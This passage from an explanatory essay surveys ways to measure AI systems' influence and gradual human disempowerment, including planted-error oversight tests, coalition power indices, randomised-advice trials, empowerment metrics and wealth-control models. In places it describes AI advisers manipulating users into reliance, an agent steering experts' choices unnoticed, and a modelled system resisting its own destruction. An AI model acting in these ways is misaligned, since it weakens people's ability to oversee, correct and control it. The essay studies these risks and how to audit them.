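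Anthropic already publishes a similar measure for research tasks. Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. "Led" means that Claude carried a task through from start to finish under supervision. Anthropic's staff delegated much more authority over how research gets done, but the figures don't show who chose the research. Someone who spends ten minutes choosing a month's experiments may influence the next model more than the agents that run them.

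Chan and colleagues point out a related problem with nearly all of their metrics. If a company automated every task except setting the research direction, progress could remain slow because people still had to do that. Automating that last task would barely change the metrics, since it takes little time and money, but it could speed up research dramatically. It might also be the most important change for the company's control over its own research.

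### A programmer who delegates

Suppose one programmer lets an agent write 95 per cent of her code. She decides what the program should do, tests it thoroughly and finishes three projects in the time one used to take. Another programmer writes every line himself, but each month he asks a chatbot what to build and always builds it. Counting AI-written code would make her seem far more subject to AI than him, even though she has gained power and he has let the chatbot make the most important decision, which is what to build.

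*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to many of the proposed metrics on the grounds that everyone could use AI to write all of their code without being disempowered in any important sense, and that many people would welcome this. Adoption is therefore not the same as influence, though it may be necessary for it, because a system that nobody uses can't redirect anything.

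Figures from inside Anthropic fit either interpretation. Engineers there made about 5.1 times as many code commits (saved changes to a program) in May 2026 as in December 2025, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents employees directed worked about six hours for every hour employees worked, and 19 hours in the research organisations. An engineer who can do five times as much has more power if she still decides what gets built and can tell when the result is wrong.

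There is some evidence that people still direct the work they give to AI agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026, so staff are putting more effort into steering. But Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. They presumably don't read all of it, and counts of hours or commits don't show whether they read the parts that matter.

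### Interviews, predictions and planted errors

The LessWrong post suggests several ways to interpret adoption figures, starting with interviews. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers conducted 66 interviews about how 58 companies that use Claude were adapting to it. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, so counting layoffs would have missed most of the effect on jobs. They also said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, which no usage statistic would show.

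Interviewers can ask who decided on a reorganisation and whether anyone could reverse it. But they can't learn about influence that people haven't noticed, and users of writing assistants often don't notice that suggestions are changing their opinions. Companies that buy Claude may also be more positive about it than companies that gave up on it.

Another approach is to test whether users can predict what the system will do. In the post's example, an artist has power over a picture if she can produce the particular image she has in mind, while someone prompting an image generator mostly chooses among whatever it produces. The post also explains that counting the available outcomes isn't enough, because someone with a remote control for the universe could do almost anything but wouldn't be very powerful if she didn't know what the buttons did.

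A prediction test needs a sensible baseline. Suppose a bank's model approves 80 of every 100 loan applications, and a loan officer predicts 82 of its decisions correctly. She could have scored 80 by guessing "approved" every time, so she has gained only 2 of a possible 20 points and barely understands the model she is supposed to supervise. Even a perfect score would not show that she could change a decision. The test suits people who are meant to control the details. An investor, by contrast, may reasonably hire a fund manager because she can't predict which shares he will pick.

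Planted errors test supervision more directly. The tester mixes examples that a reviewer should flag with ordinary ones and counts how many she misses. This can show whether a low override rate means that the system makes few errors or that the reviewer misses them, which look identical in the records.

Suppose a manager reviews 200 of an agent's proposals in a month and rejects 4 for good reasons, an override rate of 2 per cent. The company slips in 20 proposals with serious flaws and blocks any she approves from taking effect. If she catches 18 of the 20, she is reading carefully, and the agent is probably about as good as the override rate implies. If she catches 3, she finds 15 per cent of flawed proposals, so the 4 she rejected from the agent suggest that it made about 27 (4 ÷ 0.15), of which she approved about 23.

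That estimate is rough, because three catches out of 20 are compatible with a true catch rate of about 3 to 38 per cent, which would put the number of flawed proposals between 11 and 125. It also assumes that the planted flaws are as easy to spot as the real ones. A company could improve the estimate by planting more errors over several months and copying mistakes that the agent has actually made. Chan and colleagues propose recording defects in AI-generated work according to how thoroughly people had reviewed it. If approved work has as many defects as similar work that nobody looked at, the review is achieving very little.

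A commenter on the post pointed out that testers will tend to plant the mistakes they expect, and that institutions can cause oversight to fail even when the manager is able to spot the flaw. She may keep quiet because reporting it would expose her employer to liability, or report it to a department that takes three months to respond. Planted errors also can't reveal agenda control, where the agent influences which proposals reach the manager, because they only test what she does with the proposals she receives. To test for agenda control, the company would have to plant a strong proposal at the start of the process and see whether the agent passes it on.

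### Power over people through AI

The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would measure the power of the groups that build, use and regulate AI. It would combine each group's resources, the means by which it can influence others, the range of behaviour it can affect and how likely its attempts are to succeed. A panel of experts from companies, universities and civil society would help choose and weight the indicators, so there are no scores yet.

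If a cloud provider gained enough control over chips to decide which start-ups survived, a measure of its power should rise, even if people made every decision and no model had any influence of its own. If the provider let an AI agent choose the start-ups, that measure might stay the same, because the start-ups would depend on the provider just as much. An index of disempowerment by AI systems should reflect the handover to the agent but might not reflect the growth of the provider's power. Finding out whether "AI" is gaining influence over where resources go would require both measures, kept separate, because a combined score would blur the difference between a company using AI as a tool and a company losing control of it.

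### Choosing indicators for each channel

In the table below, evidence is direct if it records an AI system's authority over a resource, its part in a particular decision, or how well people check its choices. Direct evidence doesn't measure counterfactual influence, because it can't show what another decision-maker would have done. That requires a comparison, or a test of which members' votes settle a joint decision.

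| Channel | Indicator | Direct evidence? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Money that agents may invest without approval of each trade | Yes | Treats an agent that follows a fixed rule like one that chooses freely |
| Investment | Agents' share of trading volume | No | Counts the same dollar many times |
| Compute | Compute that agents assign to jobs they have selected | Yes | Companies keep it confidential |
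| Compute | Capital share of research spending | No | Rises when chips get more expensive |
| Government | Decisions in which AI supplied the options, or officials adopted its advice unchanged | Yes | Relies on officials' own accounts |
| Government | Complexity of legislation | No | Has many older causes |
| Values | AI-made share of what people read and watch | No | Measures exposure, not changed minds |
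| Several channels | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Yes | Misses options that never reached the reviewer |
| Whole economy | Labour share | No | Mixes AI with trade, unions, profits and depreciation |

Companies and government departments hold most of the direct evidence and have reasons not to share it. Chan and colleagues expect that some companies may understate how much they have automated because they fear that governments will step in. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, and that independent organisations check the companies' numbers or gather the data themselves.

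## Measuring influence by testing who determines the outcome

Suppose a city's grants committee decides by majority, and AI systems hold two of its five seats. That is 40 per cent of the seats, but the systems' influence could be much larger than that or close to zero. It depends on how the votes combine, who chose the proposals and what the three people on the committee would have decided on their own.

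### Which groups can settle a vote

RAND's model, by Moon and Boudreaux, starts from decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. The term comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive for a library over a park if the committee picks the library whenever everyone in the coalition prefers it, whatever the other members want. Any three or more of the grants committee's five members are decisive, which makes 16 decisive coalitions. The ten groups of three are minimal, meaning that each would stop being decisive if any member left.

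Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. The table shows how each of their three pathways to a loss of control (removing people, adding AI systems and controlling the agenda) would change a committee that starts with five people.

| Change | Decisive coalitions | Size of a minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions made up only of people |
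|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Two people lose their seats | 4 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Two AI systems join the five people | 64 | 4 | 5 of 35 |
| Two AI systems replace two people | 16 | 3 | 1 of 10 |
| An AI system decides which proposals reach the five people | 16 | 4 | 0 of 10 |

In the grants committee, where AI systems replaced two people, nine of the ten minimal coalitions include at least one AI system. None consists only of AI systems, so the AI systems cannot fund anything without a person's vote.

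These counts capture agenda control only if the analyst includes the shortlisting system as a member whose consent every proposal needs. Three of the five voters can then fund a proposal only if the system shortlisted it. If the analyst includes only the voters, the committee looks the same as it did before.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Everyone in that coalition has a veto, and nobody outside it can affect any choice. In an interview with RAND, Boudreaux said people might not recover from this because AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly.

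The model's end state, a single minimal coalition, can also occur when nobody has lost control to AI. A five-person committee that requires unanimity has only one minimal coalition, made up of all five members, and a human dictatorship also has only one, the dictator alone. Someone applying the model therefore has to check who is in the last coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, military decisions and critical infrastructure. They also recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if needed. The grants committee could do this by assessing one round of applications each year without AI and recording how long it takes.

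*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns a group's preferences into an outcome, and applies the criteria that social choice theorists use to judge voting rules. One standard criterion is that the rule should not pick the park if everyone prefers the library. The city could use these criteria to judge whether a system responds to residents, and RAND's metrics to find out who could overrule it.

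### How often a vote tips the result

Decisive coalitions are the groups that could settle a vote, and a power index estimates how often each member's vote decides the result. The Banzhaf index counts a member's swings, which are the cases, among all possible combinations of yes and no votes, where changing that member's vote would change the result. Dividing a member's swings by the total for all members gives the normalised index.

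If all five members of the grants committee vote independently, each member's vote decides the result when the other four split two against two. That happens in 6 of the 16 ways the others can vote, so each member has 6 swings. The two AI seats have 12 of the committee's 30 swings, or 40 per cent.

Suppose both AI seats run the same model and always vote together. They decide the result whenever the three people disagree, which is 6 of the 8 ways the people can vote. Each person has only 2 swings, because her vote matters only when the other two people agree with each other and the AI systems take the opposite side. The AI pair therefore has 6 of the 12 swings, or 50 per cent, which is more than the same two seats would have if they voted independently.

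| Voting arrangement | AI seats' share of swings | How often one person tips the result |
|---|---|---|
| All five members vote independently | 40% | 37.5% |
| The AI seats always vote together | 50% | 25% |
| The AI seats vote together, and a grant needs at least two people's votes | 25% | 37.5% |

In the last row, a rule of the kind Moon and Boudreaux suggest halves the AI pair's share, but it also makes grants harder to approve, because one person and two AI systems are no longer enough.

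The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each member's arrival makes a coalition large enough to win when members join in random order. It also gives the AI seats a combined 40 per cent when members vote independently and 50 per cent when the AI seats vote together, so the result does not depend on Banzhaf's way of counting.

This calculation assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely. Three colleagues who have worked together for years may agree on nine grants in ten, leaving the AI pair to decide only the tenth. By the same method, SKAI's vote on Samruk-Kazyna's eight-member board would determine the outcome of 27 per cent of decisions made by simple majority. But one shareholder chose all the directors, so the other seven members probably split four to three far less often than they would if they voted at random. Minutes of past meetings would give a better estimate and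 show whether two AI members ever vote differently.

### Cutting 200 proposals to five

Suppose 200 groups apply for one grant. A model cuts the list to five, and a committee chooses the winner. One way to measure each one's share of the narrowing is to count halvings, which information theory calls bits. Narrowing 200 proposals to one takes log₂(200) = 7.6 bits. The model makes the list 40 times shorter, which takes log₂(40) = 5.3 bits, or about 70 per cent of the total. The committee does the other 2.3 bits.

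This calculation is an illustration, not an established measure of influence. The model's share would still be 70 per cent if the council had told it to keep the five cheapest proposals, although the council would then have determined which proposals remained. The share would be the same whether or not the committee's favourite was among the five. If 150 of the groups were ineligible, any clerk would have removed them, and the model's share of the remaining narrowing would be 59 per cent.

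Bits can also understate agenda control. Suppose five people are choosing between three projects and rank them as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Library | Park | Bike path |
| Two | Park | Bike path | Library |
| One | Bike path | Library | Park |

Three members prefer the library to the park, four prefer the park to the bike path, and three prefer the bike path to the library, so each project loses to one of the others. A model that removes one project before the vote can make any of the three win, even if all the members vote honestly. The model would have done only 37 per cent of the narrowing, measured in bits, but determined the whole result. Social choice theorists proved in the 1970s that majority decisions on several issues at once are usually unstable like this, so whoever sets the order of votes can have great power.

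### Why a 2 per cent override rate is ambiguous

How often people reject a system's advice doesn't show what they would have decided without it. In the table, three committees each rejected two of the 100 recommendations they received.

| Committee | Cases where it would have chosen differently without advice | Rejected recommendations | Outcomes the advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the system's judgement | 2 | 2 | 0 |
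| Approves nearly everything unread | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Reads everything and finds the system's arguments good | 40 | 2 | 38 |

All three committees have an override rate of 2 per cent, but the system had no influence on the first committee's grants and determined more than a third of the grants made by the other two. Planted errors can help to distinguish the second committee from the third, while the number of changed outcomes can't. Boudreaux suggests tracking the override rate over time, together with how long people have to decide and how many tasks the system covers. A fall from 20 per cent to 2 per cent while the time per proposal drops from an hour to three minutes would be more informative than either change alone.

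### Swapping the model

The simplest test of counterfactual influence is to give the same proposals and instructions to another model. The tester should first run the original model twice, because its answers may vary. Suppose two runs of the original share four of their five shortlisted proposals, while the original and its replacement share only two. Of the three proposals that differ between the models, about one is due to chance and roughly two are due to the choice of model. The committee should then choose a winner from each list. If it picks the same proposal from both, the model influenced what the committee read but not who got the money.

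Two models with the same preference for AI-written text might produce identical shortlists, so the city should also compare its model's shortlist with one made by people or by a simple written rule. It can run these comparisons on past applications, which puts nobody's grant at risk.

Shortlists also need a check for agenda control. The tester can add two of the 195 rejected proposals, unmarked, to the shortlist of five and count how often the committee picks one. If it picks one about two times in seven, the shortlist is no better, by the committee's judgement, than the proposals the model rejected. Even if it never picks one, the model may have rejected an excellent proposal that the test missed. If only one of the 195 was excellent, two random picks have about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Drawing the extra proposals from those the model nearly chose raises that chance, but misses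 an excellent proposal that the model ranked last.

### Randomising the advice

Swapping models works well when the system decides alone. If it advises a person, the tester can randomise the advice and see whether her decision changes with it:

effect of advice = share who choose A when the system favours A − share who choose A when the system favours B.

The effect is 0 if everyone ignores the advice and 100 percentage points if everyone follows it.

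Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, which tested the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence. In the underlying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) analyse a policy with the coding agent Claude Code.

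The analysts had to recommend expanding or ending the policy, a fictional advice programme for farms. This involved deciding, for example, how to measure productivity and whether to calculate results for all farms in the cooperative or only those enrolled. For four such decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had to argue honestly and, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* (2026), change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

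On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time and the other option 14 per cent of the time, so the effect of the advice was about 72 points. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. Mediafax reports that 54 per cent of people favoured expansion when the agent did and 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative, a gap that could be due to chance with so few people. But the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It suggests that an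 agent can influence whether a programme keeps its funding by steering the choice of method, even if the analyst makes the final recommendation.

Most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Companies that ask staff how much AI contributed to a decision will therefore probably get answers that are too low.

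The trial doesn't show that the analysts were careless. Both options were defensible, so they may have accepted a good argument, and nobody had money or a farm at stake. The 50 analysts who used AI finished in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for the 11 who chose to work without it. Three of the 50 made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11. The 11 were less experienced on average, so the difference may not be due to the agent.

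A single session also can't show what happens after a year of use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses how to define and test an algorithm's effect when people use it repeatedly. If a city randomises the advice at each meeting, good advice in March may make the committee trust the advice more in April, so April's decisions would partly reflect March's advice. Assigning whole committees to different systems for a year avoids this problem, but needs many committees.

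### Counting what a person can still bring about

The tests so far ask whether an AI system changed a decision. Another group of measures asks how much a person could still achieve if she tried. The oldest of these is information-theoretic empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005:

empowerment = the maximum, over p, of I(A; S).

A is the person's action, S is the state of the world that follows, and p is the set of probabilities with which she picks each action. The mutual information, I(A; S), is the number of bits of information that her action gives about S. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) that any choice of p can produce. If a committee acting as one person can pick any of 200 proposals, and its choice always takes effect, it has 7.6 bits of empowerment. If it has to pick from a shortlist of five, it has 2.3 bits.

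One member's vote has much less effect than this. If the other four members vote at random and independently, her voting yes instead of no raises the chance of approval from 31 to 69 per cent, so she has 0.10 bits of empowerment. If the two AI seats always vote together, her vote raises the chance only from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent, and her empowerment falls by half, to 0.05 bits.

This measure ignores whether anybody wants the results she can bring about, or could find the right one. Offering her 200 nearly identical playgrounds would raise it as much as offering 200 different projects. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead count the goals that a person could attain. For each possible goal they define a capability C. It is 1 if she has already attained the goal and 0 if she never could. Otherwise, it is her average capability after the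 next step, multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1 because later success counts for less. A person's power I then combines her capabilities for all n goals:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ).

The parameter ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to goals a person can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Suppose a committee member gets the proposal she wants 60 per cent of the time when she has five to read. Ignoring delays, the sum in brackets is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8, or the equivalent of 1.8 fully reliable choices. In Heitzig and Potham's model of fallible choice, she would succeed about 40 per cent of the time with ten proposals and 3 per cent with 200, giving sums of 1.6 and 0.17. Five is therefore the best number for her.

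By this measure, a shortlist can increase a person's power, whereas the same shortlist reduces information-theoretic empowerment by 5.3 bits. An increase seems right for someone without time to read 200 proposals. But the measure treats all possible goals alike, because Heitzig and Potham don't want an AI system to rely on guesses about what people want. A shortlist of the five proposals that the committee likes least would therefore score as highly as a shortlist of its five favourites.

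To combine the power of several people, I₁, I₂ and so on, into an overall figure P, they use:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …).

The positive parameter ξ (xi) sets how much inequality lowers the total. With ξ = 1, two residents with 3 bits each give P = 2, while residents with 5 bits and 1 bit give only about 0.9. At the same ξ, if two residents have 1 bit each, no gain for one, however large, can make up for the other losing her bit.

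A last formula combines P over time and across possible futures:

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + d × 2^(−ηP₁) + d² × 2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ].

P₀ is the present value of P, P₁ the value after one step, and so on. The discount d lies between 0 and 1, η (eta) penalises power that varies over time, ρ (rho) penalises uncertainty, and E averages over possible futures. Heitzig and Potham intend L as a quantity an AI system could try to increase. They expect that a system doing so would in many cases ask for confirmation and divide resources fairly.

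The measure leaves out the AI system's own power, which is a serious limitation when judging who determines an allocation. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a system could help people while gaining more power than they do, for example by making research discoveries that only it could fully use. They also found that the system would probably stop people from destroying it, because people would then lose its help. These results come from simple theoretical situations, and nobody has tested the measure with real users. To apply it to a city, officials would need a list of everything residents might want and a reliable model of how they behave, and they would have to make value judgements to set its parameters.

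### An index for advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, applies the same general idea to an adviser that can only talk. Its influence is ε (epsilon), the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows its messages. In each round she does what the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes according to the rule:

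next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + b × (1 − ε).

Here δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades, and b is how much the latest message increases it. b may be zero for a useful answer and higher for a flattering one. The factor (1 − ε) is her remaining independence.

The disempowerment index compares what she could expect at the start without an adviser with what she can expect now, both judged by her original preferences:

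disempowerment = V₀ − V.

V₀ is the value she could have achieved alone from the starting point, and V is what she can expect now with the actual adviser, on average over the ways things could have gone. The index becomes more useful when split into parts. Let A be what she could achieve from her present position without an adviser, and W what she could guarantee if the adviser sent the worst possible messages. Then:

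disempowerment = (V₀ − A) + (A − W) − (V − W).

Oberman calls V₀ − A the displacement term, because it measures how far earlier advice has already steered the world. The channel term, A − W, is the guarantee that the person being advised has lost by relying on the adviser. The last term, V − W, is a credit for how much better the adviser is than the worst possible one.

Suppose the grants committee could once have achieved 100 points of value alone. After three years of advice it has signed long contracts, and it could now achieve 90 without the adviser. It could guarantee 60 with the worst adviser, and it expects 85 with its actual one. The index is 10 + 30 − 25 = 15, where 10 is the drop in what the committee could achieve alone, 30 is the gap between having no adviser and having the worst one, and 25 is how far the actual adviser exceeds the worst. If the adviser improved and the committee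 expected 100, the index would fall to zero, but the value the committee could guarantee would still be 30 points below what it could achieve without the adviser. A city should therefore look at the separate terms as well as the total.

The model also shows why short trials can miss the problem. In one example, an adviser gets approval for each answer, and more from users who rely on it. A message that builds reliance immediately lowers its approval by 0.1 points and closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap to full reliance. With a discount factor of 0.95, the adviser does best never to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but building it becomes worthwhile in sessions of 16. If sessions never end and reliance never fades, the adviser keeps building it for 64 rounds, until the person follows about 47 per cent of its messages.

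People's approval is a weak check here, because relying on the adviser makes them more likely to approve of it. Checking each message also helps little, because a message that builds reliance may recommend exactly what the person already planned to do. A cap on ε that the conversation cannot change limits the channel term, and resetting the system's memory often enough removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance. Neither measure recovers resources that past advice has already diverted, and both lose some of the benefits of good advice.

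Oberman's conclusions are mathematical results about a simplified model of a person. The model doesn't cover people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who hears a suggested detour, guesses that there is traffic and picks a third route. It also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skills they no longer practise.

Randomised trials of advice could supply the missing data, though. If people either follow the message or do what they would have done anyway, the difference such a trial measures corresponds to ε. On that assumption, ε was about 0.72 for the analysts' four decisions. The match is rough because the trial can't separate people who were persuaded from people who went along without being persuaded. Repeating such a trial with the same people after a month and after a year would show whether reliance grows as Oberman's rule assumes.

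### Data, blind spots and cheating

The methods need different kinds of data, and the organisations under test could cheat on each of them in different ways.

| Method | Data needed | Main blind spot | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive coalitions and power indices | Voting rules, and ideally past votes | Advice, and filters that nobody listed | Fill the human seats with people who always agree |
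| Share of narrowing in bits | Length of the list at each stage | Whether the model removed good proposals | Filter the list once before counting starts |
| Model swap | Saved inputs, another model or human judges | Biases that the original and replacement share | Choose a nearly identical replacement |
| Randomised advice | Many similar decisions and permission to alter the advice | Options that neither version offers | Make the advice unusually even-handed during the test |
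| Information-theoretic empowerment | Every action and its likely results | Whether anyone wants the results | Add trivial options |
| Heitzig and Potham's power metric | Possible goals and a model of human behaviour | The AI system's own power | Assume that people are good at getting what they want |
| Oberman's index | Reliance over time and an estimate of unaided performance | Changed preferences and lost skills | Understate what people could do alone |

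Coalition metrics are the easiest to start with, since an auditor needs little more than the rules for making the decision. Model swaps need no human subjects if the system decides alone. Randomised advice gives the best evidence about people's decisions. An outside tester can make cheating hard by keeping the test secret from the people involved and, where possible, from the system's developer. People should still agree in advance to take part.

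The largest decisions are the hardest to test this way because they are rare. Detecting an 18-point difference like the one in the analysts' final recommendations would take about 240 independent decisions by the usual statistical standards. A committee that awards one grant a month would need 20 years to make that many. It could use simulated or past cases instead, but its members might judge those differently from cases that determine who gets the money. The methods also measure influence on only one committee or person at a time, so they complement economy-wide indicators like those of Kulveit and colleagues.

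## Whether the channels add up to a loss of human control

A bank, a ministry and a city could each test their AI systems, find that the systems change few decisions, and still be part of a large shift in who directs society's resources. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a shift, which they call gradual disempowerment, could build up as firms, officials and households each hand over a little more control to AI because it saves money or gives better results. It would not require AI systems to plot or their abilities to jump suddenly.

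### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately and partly because they need people's work and thought.
3. If they need people less, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where they already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
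5. When one of them stops serving people, it makes the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen responded by asking when humans were ever in control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts that nobody was in charge and thinks institutions often serve people badly. But he argues that human choices, some counting for far more than others, still shaped events more than anything else did, and that institutions that failed people badly enough eventually had to change. The argument that humans could lose control doesn't require institutions to have served people well, because it concerns whether people can still force a correction.

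It is harder to show that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Rich countries look after pensioners, who do little paid work, and their courts protect individuals who could never defend themselves against everyone else. Laws and elections might keep doing this even if AI did most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that states extended schooling and political rights when they needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and that the same need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Countries that look after pensioners also still need the pensioners' children to work. But no state has managed without most of its people's labour, so we can't tell from history how a wealthy democracy with working courts would behave if it could do without that labour.

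The best objection to the economic part of the argument is that people who lose their wages can still keep their property. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, according to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The owners could have AI systems invest the money for them. The law helps owners keep their property, since almost no legal system lets AI systems own any. Cowen also expects ownership to be spread widely, with many AI systems checking one another.

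In reply, Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay in which Millidge points out that the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. David Duvenaud, one of their co-authors, similarly told Wilbin in an interview that kings once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. These examples are weaker than they look because land was one kind of asset in a changing economy, whereas a modern saver can own shares in every listed company, including those that make AI.

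Competition among owners is a better reply. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, describes a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital. He argues that if people only slow such a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. They would lose control over what the company does, but they would keep the dividends and could still spend them as they liked. The Alignment Forum post assumes that only a small fraction of people will own capital. On that assumption, everyone else would lose their wages without gaining dividends, and much of their influence would pass to other people before any passed to AI systems.

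Culture offers the clearest illustration of the claim that AI systems would pursue harmful rewards more effectively. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers eventually ran out of them, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users wrote about it online, their posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out something similar in models from other companies.

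One objection is that people can aim AI at better targets. Developers did this with Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and the harm was small. But nobody made money from Sydney, so the case doesn't show whether developers would do the same when the harmful behaviour was profitable.

### When one system tries to correct another

Suppose haulage firms replace their drivers with AI. Their profits rise, and they spend some of the money on lobbying for looser automation rules and on adverts that make driverless lorries popular. Looser rules and public approval raise profits again. The drivers, meanwhile, have less money to campaign with and can no longer put pressure on the firms by threatening to strike. The firms' economic influence has given them political and cultural influence, which in turn has increased their economic influence, although each firm only wanted cheaper deliveries.

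Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, so these systems may restrain one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence spreads just as easily through the same connections, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway both law and public attitudes. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, which supports the view that the systems restrain one another. But those restrictions came from human officials, doctors and voters, whom firms and governments still needed.

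Correcting one system with another can also create a new dependence, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Taxing the haulage firms to pay each former driver €1,500 a month would solve the drivers' money problem. But their security would then depend entirely on the government staying responsive to them, and it would have less reason to because it would no longer rely on their taxes.

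The same difficulty arises elsewhere. A government that regulates AI-made content to protect its citizens gains power over what they read. Giving citizens more direct votes restrains the government but also gives more influence to whoever can change their minds. Redistribution still helps, since a driver with €1,500 a month has more say over what the economy produces than a driver with nothing. But a payment written into a constitution, or shares he owns outright, would protect him better than a payment a minister can cut.

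### How fast control of wealth could move

Let s be the share of all wealth that AI systems control, whether or not they own it. The odds s/(1 − s) compare AI-controlled wealth with everything people control themselves. If the two grow at different rates, then:

next year's odds = this year's odds × (growth factor of AI-controlled wealth ÷ growth factor of other wealth).

If s, the share of wealth that AI systems control, starts at 0.1 per cent, the ratio of AI-controlled wealth to the rest is 1 to 999. If AI-controlled wealth grows by 20 per cent a year and the rest by 5 per cent, this ratio rises by a factor of 1.20 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.143, each year. AI systems control half of all wealth when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(999) ÷ ln(1.143), or about 52 years. After 26 years, they would control only 3 per cent.

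The share of wealth that people control can shrink even if their wealth and the wealth AI systems control grow at the same rate, if people keep handing wealth over. If they delegate 2 per cent of what they still control each year, their share falls from 99.9 per cent to half in about 34 years.

| What happens each year, starting from 0.1% | Years until AI systems control half |
|---|---|
| AI-controlled wealth grows 7.7%, the rest 7% | About 1,060 |
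| AI-controlled wealth grows 10%, the rest 5% | About 148 |
| AI-controlled wealth grows 20%, the rest 5% | About 52 |
| Equal growth, and people delegate 2% of what they control | About 34 |
| Growth of 20% against 5%, and people delegate 2% | About 14 |
| Equal growth, people delegate 2% and take back 3% of what AI systems control | Never: the share levels off at 40% |

The top row uses the advantage that JPMorgan's best agent had over an ordinary portfolio in its backtest. With that advantage, skill at picking investments would take about a thousand years to produce parity. Delegation would produce it much faster, and fastest when AI systems also earn more, because each year's new money then grows at the higher rate.

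The starting share matters less than one might expect. With growth of 20 per cent against 5 per cent, starting at 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent adds only 17 years.

The calculation has several weaknesses. It assumes constant growth rates of 20 and 5 per cent, but once AI systems controlled half of all wealth, total wealth would be growing by 12.5 per cent a year, faster than any large economy has sustained for decades. It treats AI systems as one block, although they might be a million agents working for a million owners with conflicting instructions. It also measures authority rather than counterfactual influence. Finally, holding half of all wealth is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Someone with 30 per cent of a company's shares can control it if the other shareholders never vote together, while people with 40 per cent of the world's wealth and all of its votes could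 still write the laws.

### Getting richer while losing influence

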